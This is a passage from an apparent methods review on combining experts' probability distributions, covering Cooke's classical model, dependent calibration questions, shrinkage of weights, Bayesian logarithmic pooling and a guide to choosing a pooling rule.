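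Performance weights have also done well when the experts are language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied them to a panel of different models answering multiple-choice exam questions. On the MMLU benchmark, the weighted panel got 94.3% right and the equally weighted panel got 92.1%. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the figures were 87.8% and 83.8%, although equal weights led to slightly fewer confident mistakes. Analysts can give language models as many calibration questions as they like, instead of the ten or so that a human panel usually answers.

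### Weights that depend on a few questions

With so few questions, the weights can be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets and sea level, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions. When Cooke and colleagues recomputed the weights using every subset of 13 questions, eight experts received weight at least once, and the weights of seven of them ranged from 0 to 1. They accept that their cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

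Hartley and French add that the classical model often gives all the weight to one expert, which excluded panel members may see as undemocratic. It also gives little weight to experts whose consistent bias the analyst could have corrected. But they note that the classical model is quick, easy to explain and open to audit.

The accuracy score also assumes that the calibration questions are independent. Suppose the planner asks about last year's demand in ten regions, and an unusually mild winter reduced it in all of them. A well-calibrated analyst could miss in the same direction many times because of that one winter. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated this problem and found that a test meant to reject 5% of calibrated experts could reject up to 68%.

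The simplest correction divides $T$ by the design effect, which is the number of questions divided by the number of independent questions they are equivalent to. With a design effect of 2, the two experts' scores change from 0.68 and 0.014 to 0.86 and 0.15, so the ratio between them falls from about 50 to less than six. When Calleo applied design effects between 1.25 and 2 to 45 published studies, more than 5% of the total weight moved between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies. In three studies with related questions, 18 to 21 questions were equivalent to 11 to 13 independent ones.

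Shrinkage is another possible remedy for unstable weights. In *Shrinking the Variance in Experts' "Classical" Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation*, Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues (2023) treat an expert's weight as a noisy measurement that would change with different questions. They pull each weight toward a weighted average of the panel's weights, using the same formula that pulls the planner's regional forecasts toward the consensus. Weights that vary more across sets of questions move a larger fraction of the way to that average.

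Dharmarathne and colleagues first tested shrinkage on two old studies with unusually many calibration questions, using ten to set the weights and the rest to score the pool. Shrinkage raised the accuracy score from 0.750 to 0.759 in one study and lowered it from 0.015 to 0.004 in the other. The information scores rose slightly in both. They had expected an improvement and call the result inconclusive.

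They then tested whether shrinkage could make up for missing questions. In 49 studies, weights shrunk using samples of seven questions performed about as well as the classical weights based on the usual ten or more. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they drew 100 samples of seven from each study's full set. Together the samples used every question, so a study with only seven would have less information. They also scored the pools on the same questions that had set the weights.

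### Learning the weights of a logarithmic pool

If there are data on the quantity itself, the analyst can learn the weights from them instead. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, put a prior on the weights of a logarithmic pool and update it by Bayes' rule. This model is also hierarchical, but its upper level describes the weights, and all the sources still describe a single quantity.

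In one example, four experts put a device's expected probability of survival at 0.95, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.70, and nine out of ten devices then survived a test. The hierarchical model's updated weights averaged 0.26, 0.24, 0.27 and 0.23, close to equal weighting. A competing method that chooses weights to make the pooled distribution as spread out as possible gave all the weight to the fourth expert, whose distribution was the vaguest and fitted the test results worst.

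Even a large amount of data can leave the experts' weights uncertain. Carvalho and colleagues considered three experts whose distributions for a success probability centred on 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. After 10,000 trials with a 50% success rate, the posterior favoured the middle expert, but the weights were still quite uncertain. This is because the trials, however many there are, provide information about only one value of the unknown quantity, which is a single piece of evidence about the weights.

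The method is most useful when one source is badly wrong. In 1978, influenza infected 512 of the 763 boys at an English boarding school. Carvalho and colleagues estimated the outbreak's reproductive number by pooling a vague distribution with an informative one centred on 1.5 and based on earlier outbreaks. This outbreak spread much faster than usual. The model gave the vague distribution an average weight of 0.77, so the earlier studies had less influence than with equal weights. This weight ranged widely, from 0.21 to 0.99.

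In a logarithmic pool, a single expert can still rule out values for the whole pool by giving them zero probability, whatever positive weights the model learns. The logarithmic pool's main theoretical advantage is that if all the experts receive the same new data, updating their distributions before pooling gives the same result as updating the pooled distribution.

### Choosing a rule

What the sources' probabilities mean matters more than which pooling rule has the best average record. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work this out for two sources and a yes-or-no question. Suppose the sources report probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8. If each probability applies to one of two equally likely scenarios, the right answer is the average, 0.55. If the sources have independent evidence and both started from a probability of 50%, the right answer comes from multiplying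 their odds, which gives 0.63. If both started from 20%, the product must also be divided by the prior odds so that the shared prior is counted only once, which gives 0.87.

Analysts tend to use the simplest pooling method. Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, reviewed 41 publications on using expert opinion in clinical trials. Seventeen pooled the distributions with a formula, usually with equal weights, and twelve had the experts agree on one distribution through discussion. Equal weights avoid arguments over which expert is better but tend to give wide distributions. This is a drawback in rare diseases, where trials have few patients and the prior has to contribute more.

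For a planner, the purpose and the available calibration data suggest these starting points:

| Situation | Rule to start with | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Each source covers a different quantity | Uncertain-observation model | The prior on $\tau$ |
| One quantity, and each source has separate evidence | Uncertain-observation model, after dividing out any shared prior | Errors the sources have in common |
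| One quantity, similar evidence, no calibration questions | Median-and-width model, or a linear pool with equal weights | Overconfidence, which neither rule corrects |
| One quantity and ten or more calibration questions | Median-and-width model with inflation factors, or the classical model | Whether the questions are independent, and whether the weights survive dropping a few |
| Sources describe alternative scenarios, only one of which will happen | Linear pool, with the scenarios' probabilities as weights | The scenario probabilities |

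With a long record of forecasts and outcomes, the planner can estimate the weights directly. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) does this for language models' forecasts, fitting the coefficients of linear and log-odds pools to past questions.

The choice of method also depends on the number of sources. With two or three forecasts of one quantity, an equally weighted linear pool is easier to defend than a hierarchical model, unless the planner has outside evidence about how much such forecasts differ. Five to twenty forecasts give a hierarchical model enough information to be useful. With a larger panel, the planner should plot the individual distributions first and, if the experts have split into two camps, use a linear pool, which shows both.
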